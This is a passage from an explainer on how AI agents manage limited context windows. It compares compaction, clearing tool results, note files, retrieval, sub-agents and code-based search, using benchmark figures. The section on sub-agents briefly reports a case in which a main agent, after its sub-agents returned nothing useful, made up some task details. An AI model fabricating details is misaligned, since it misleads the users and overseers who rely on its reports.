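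Gamage recommends restating prohibitions at least every 7 turns for Qwen and every 10 for Mistral. In Kutomanov's review, repeating all requirements at the end of a conversation also raised compliance. Nobody has measured whether compliance with a rule that has real consequences, such as one against deleting files without asking, declines as fast as compliance with a formatting rule. A harness can enforce that kind of rule by refusing to run the command, however long the conversation gets.

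### Changing one thing at a time

Developers have several ways to keep a window from filling up. Zeng and colleagues added six of them, one at a time, to the same agent in environments of 128,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Change to the harness | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Summarize the history | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
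| Delete old tool results | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Delete old reasoning | 12.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Tell the model how much room is left | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| Let the model keep notes in files | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Let the model call tools from code | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

Each of the 75 tasks is worth 1.3 points, so summarizing and deleting changed the result by only one or two tasks, except that Gemini completed five more when the harness deleted its old reasoning. These results may understate the effect of the three changes, because the harness summarized or deleted for Gemini and GPT-5.2 only after the context passed 200,000 tokens. Without any changes, the average run was 101,000 tokens long for Gemini and 141,000 for GPT-5.2, so many runs probably never reached that threshold.

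Calling tools from code was the only change that helped each of the three models complete at least seven more tasks. Showing the models how much room was left in their context windows helped Gemini complete nine more tasks, but DeepSeek completed five fewer.

### Compaction

Compaction replaces older context with a summary that the model writes, and the agent continues from the summary. In Anthropic's service for developers, this happens by default when the context reaches 150,000 tokens. Developers can change the threshold and replace the standard summary instructions, for example to require that the summary keep every number with its source.

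Isabella He ran the research agent again with a threshold of 180,000 tokens. Once it had read all eight articles, the model wrote a summary of 2,783 tokens, and the next call contained 5,635 tokens in total. A search of the summary found all three central facts in the guide's test, such as the 18-day median lifespan of a laboratory worm, but none of the three details from the articles' appendix tables. This is one run with six facts, and the test only looked for strings such as "18", so it illustrates the loss without measuring how often it happens.

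A summary can drop details that matter later, and nobody knows in advance which ones. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that tool results mix prose and code, which survive strong compression, with file paths, identifiers and checksums, where one wrong character can make a later command fail.

Lin and colleagues measured a severe case of information loss from summarization on BEAM, a test with questions about a conversation history of 10 million tokens. Their system scored 73.1 when it could search the original records. When summaries replaced the originals, it scored 19.9 overall and close to zero on questions that depended on exact values. An agent's own compaction should lose less than this, since the model at least has its task in context when it writes the summary.

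A summary lets an agent keep working after its window fills. With compaction, DeepSeek-V3.2's average run on LOCA-bench grew from 191,000 tokens to almost 1.5 million, more than ten times its window, and the model completed 10 tasks instead of 8.

### Clearing old tool results

Clearing replaces old tool results with a short placeholder and leaves the agent's own words in place. The record of each call also stays, so the context still shows that the agent opened a certain file, and the agent can open it again. When Isabella He cleared two of the three articles in a list of messages, the list shrank from 128,740 to 43,060 tokens. Clearing doesn't need the extra model call that compaction uses to write its summary.

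This method suits results that the agent can get again, such as the contents of a file that hasn't changed. It is riskier for the output of a test that the agent ran before editing the code, because running the test again may give a different result. The agent also has to realize that it needs the old result, and the placeholder doesn't show whether a removed file contradicts the one it is reading now.

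By default, Anthropic's service starts clearing tool results at 100,000 tokens and keeps those from the last three calls. Developers can exempt particular tools to protect results that the agent could not fetch again.

### Notes and files outside the window

An agent can also write notes to a file or database and read them back later. These notes, including any that are wrong, survive compaction and the end of a session, but they contain only what the agent judged worth writing down.

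Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, tested the use of notes in a conversation about planning a trip. The user mentioned five lasting constraints, such as being vegetarian, and at the end asked the model to list them. The harness showed the model only the last four messages, which no longer included the constraints. Four models, from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5.5, held the conversation five times under each condition.

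| Condition | Constraints recalled, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| No memory | 0 in every run |
| Told that old messages disappear | 0 in every run |
| Repeats all constraints at the end of every reply | 5 in every run |
| Saves facts to a store and searches it | 3.6 to 4.8, depending on the model |
| Same, with near-duplicate entries blocked | 4.8 to 5.0, depending on the model |

Telling the model that its messages would disappear did not help, because it had nowhere else to put the facts. The store never lost an entry, but the models missed constraints because they saved the same one up to four times in different words and then searched the store only once. That search returned eight entries, so duplicates pushed some constraints out. Similar entries competed for a limited number of places, as they do for attention in a long context.

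Repeating everything is simple and worked perfectly with five facts, but every reply has to include every fact. In a 25-turn version, it cost 23 to 58 percent more than a conversation without memory, compared with 0 to 26 percent more for the store without duplicates. The difference should be larger with more facts, but Khan and Lipizzi did not test more than five.

How much an agent gains from notes also depends on the model. On LOCA-bench, GPT-5.2 and Gemini did better when they could keep notes in files, while DeepSeek did slightly worse. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model stays focused over millions of tokens and uses its own notes to improve its work. Fable 5's window holds one million tokens, so the harness must have removed or replaced part of the context in such runs. In the card game Slay the Spire, access to files that persisted between sessions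 improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Fable also reached the final act three times as often.

Anthropic's announcement gives these results only as ratios. A gain of 3 points against 1 and a gain of 30 against 10 would both fit, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Still, both this comparison and the differences on LOCA-bench suggest that the ability to keep useful notes improves from one model to the next.

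### Fetching passages on demand

With retrieval, documents stay outside the window, and a search program copies in the passages that seem relevant. Usually, the documents are cut into short chunks, and an embedding model is used to find the chunks closest in meaning to the question. An agent can also do the searching itself. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents*, Anthropic recommends that agents keep only light references to data, such as file paths, and load the data when they need it. Its coding agent, Claude Code, works this way.

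Retrieval saves the most space when the answer is in one place. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval on 50 questions that each need two to four facts from different news articles. They cut 609 articles into 6,296 chunks and retrieved the top 10 for each question. Those chunks contained at least one needed fact for 82 percent of the questions, but all the needed facts for only 19 percent.

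The search compares each chunk with the question, and the second fact often resembles the question less than the first does. Suppose a user asks where the founder of a company was born. A passage about the company mentions the founder's name, but the passage about the birthplace may not mention the company.

The researchers also ran a test adapted from NoLiMa, in which the question and the sentence needed to answer it share few words. The search had to return about 200,000 characters of a million-character text to be certain of including that sentence.

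An agent that reads the first result and then searches for the founder's name can get around part of this problem. Banerjee and colleagues did not test repeated searches like this, or searches that match both meaning and exact words, so their figures apply only to the simplest form of retrieval.

Slow searches can also limit how often an agent searches. Khan and Lipizzi had models sort 24 security alerts, 12 of them reworded duplicates. Before each investigation, the harness checked a store for earlier ones, and these checks could take at most 100 milliseconds per turn. When the store ran inside the agent's own program, the agents never repeated an investigation. When each check took 110 milliseconds, as it might with a store on a distant server, none finished within the limit, and the agents repeated an average of 7.2 of the 12 duplicate investigations. Loading the whole store into the context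 once per turn worked almost as well as the fast checks, with 0.4 to 0.6 repeats. The researchers chose the 100-millisecond limit, but even with 500 milliseconds per turn, agents using the slow store made 1.6 repeats.

### Sub-agents with their own windows

A main agent can hand part of its work to a sub-agent, which starts with a fresh window, reads what it needs and sends back a short report. Ten sub-agents could each read 100,000 tokens while the main agent's context grows by only a few thousand. The main agent does not receive anything a sub-agent read but left out of its report. A sub-agent also starts with only what the main agent told it about the task.

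On LOCA-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 34.0 percent of the tasks at 128,000 tokens in the plain harness, but only 26.7 percent in Anthropic's own agent software, which offers sub-agents and compaction. Zeng and colleagues describe runs where the model started many sub-agents to collect information on quizzes and assignments but did not give them the tools to look it up. The sub-agents returned nothing useful, so the main agent had to start over with a fuller window and eventually made up some of the details.

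This is a single comparison with a model from November 2025, and the two harnesses differ in more than their use of sub-agents. It shows that a model has to know how to delegate, but not how much a current model would gain from delegating.

### Searching the context with code

Code can keep material out of the window altogether. If an agent needs the products with low stock, it can write a short program that fetches every page of the catalog and prints only the products below the limit. The model then reads 10 lines instead of 200 product entries. The program also avoids the mistake of the agent in the shop task, which stopped after the first page.

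Recursive language models, a method from 2025, keep a long prompt outside the model's context window, as a variable in a Python session. The model writes code to search the text or cut it into pieces. It can also call another copy of itself on a piece and use the answer in its program, so no single call has to process the whole text.

Lin and colleagues extended the idea to everything an agent has done. Their system, Scroll, works as follows:

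1. It writes every message and tool result to a log on disk, each with a permanent number.
2. The model writes Python code to search the log, fetch entries by number and compute with them. The variables remain available in later calls.
3. Only what the code prints enters the model's context.
4. When the context gets too long, Scroll removes old parts and leaves one-line headlines with the numbers of the removed entries.

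The model can then retrieve the original wording at any time. Clearing and search help only if the agent remembers that there is something to look for, and the headlines address this weakness.

Lin and colleagues compared four ways of managing the context on LOCA-bench, all with Qwen3.8-Max and the same tools. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Method | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
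|---|---|---|
| Summarize the history | 86.7 | 65.3 |
| Remove old history and let the model search it | 88.0 | 66.7 |
| Call tools from code | 89.3 | 85.3 |
| Scroll | 89.3 | 86.7 |

At 128,000 tokens, the methods' scores differ by at most two tasks. At 256,000, the two methods that use code are far ahead and differ by only one task. Nearly all of Scroll's advantage on this test therefore comes from letting the model write code, rather than from the log and the headlines.

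The log matters more when the history is too long for any window. On the history of 10 million tokens, Scroll scored 73.1. The best earlier system in the comparison, which uses a different model, scored 68.0. The typical question needed 105,000 tokens of input, about 1 percent of the history. The score dropped by 7.3 points when the model could search the log only with ordinary tool calls and could not keep variables in Python. Without the headlines, it dropped by 1.8 points.

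Code is weakest when the answer depends on judging many records. Scroll scored 70.5 on questions that asked for a summary, while a system that prepared digests in advance scored 91.9. On questions that combine several sessions, Scroll scored only 21.9, because the model's search conditions were too narrow and missed part of the evidence. Models also do badly on tasks like these when they read the whole text. Smaller or older models also gained less. With Scroll, Kimi K2.7 completed 32 percent of the LOCA-bench tasks at 256,000 tokens, and a small Qwen model completed 23 percent.

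### The case for loading everything

All these remedies require a person or program to decide what the model will see. Loading everything avoids that decision. The model reads the question together with all the material, so a low search ranking can't exclude any of it.

Banerjee and colleagues found that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered 78 to 86 percent of the news questions correctly when they read whole articles, and 44 to 60 percent when they read the 10 best chunks found by search. The comparison is uneven because the loaded text, about 63,000 tokens, always included the right articles and only 20 others, while the search had to find the right articles among 609. The researchers warn against treating the gap as a direct comparison.

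Their fairer test gave both methods the same 11 research papers for each question. Questions referred to a paper by an author's name or a few words of its title, as people often do, but a chunk from the middle of a paper usually doesn't include its author's name. Loading all the papers beat the better of two forms of retrieval for all five models, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two to five of the 38 questions. Models that received only chunks also wrongly declined to answer in 24 to 40 percent of cases, compared with 13 to 18 percent for models that received all the papers.

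The advantage lasts only as long as everything fits. Khan and Lipizzi simulated agents that learn one fact per turn and can see only the last few turns. The agents failed exactly when the oldest fact they needed was further back than the window reached. The simulation used no language model, so it shows the arithmetic of a limited window but not how well models read what is in it. For a real agent, the relevant number is the distance back to the earliest fact it still needs. An agent that starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 5,000 per step fills a million-token window after about 200 steps. If it needs something from the first step after that, it must have kept that information some other way.

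In practice, loading everything becomes unreliable well before that point. GPT-5.2 completed 72 percent of the LOCA-bench tasks in the smallest environments and 39 percent at 128,000 tokens, although its window could hold three times as much. Newer models can handle longer contexts before becoming unreliable, but they still decline. Qwen3.8-Max, for example, fell from 87 to 65 percent. The cost of rereading the whole context at every step is another reason not to load everything.

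For a fixed set of documents that takes up a small part of the window, loading everything is usually better, especially when the answer depends on several of them. For an agent that works for hours, the evidence favors keeping the originals outside the window and loading selected parts, provided the model is good at writing code. Summaries alone are the weakest option when exact details may matter later.

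### Products that pass on less than the window holds

The window size on a model's specification page is an upper limit, and how much of it gets used depends on the product built on the model. If a developer turns on compaction in Anthropic's service and keeps the default threshold, a summary replaces the history after at most about 15 percent of a million-token window has been used. The official harness for ARC-AGI-3 dropped old messages long before the window was full. Chat products may set lower limits for some subscriptions, or search an uploaded file for passages instead of loading all of it.

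In June 2026, users of Google's Gemini complained that the product gave the model less text than its window could hold. Such complaints are hard to check, because a model that never received a passage and a model that overlooked it can give the same wrong answer. Developers who call a model directly can see how many input tokens each call used, but users of a chat product usually can't. A failure in a chat product is therefore weak evidence about what the underlying model can do with a full window.
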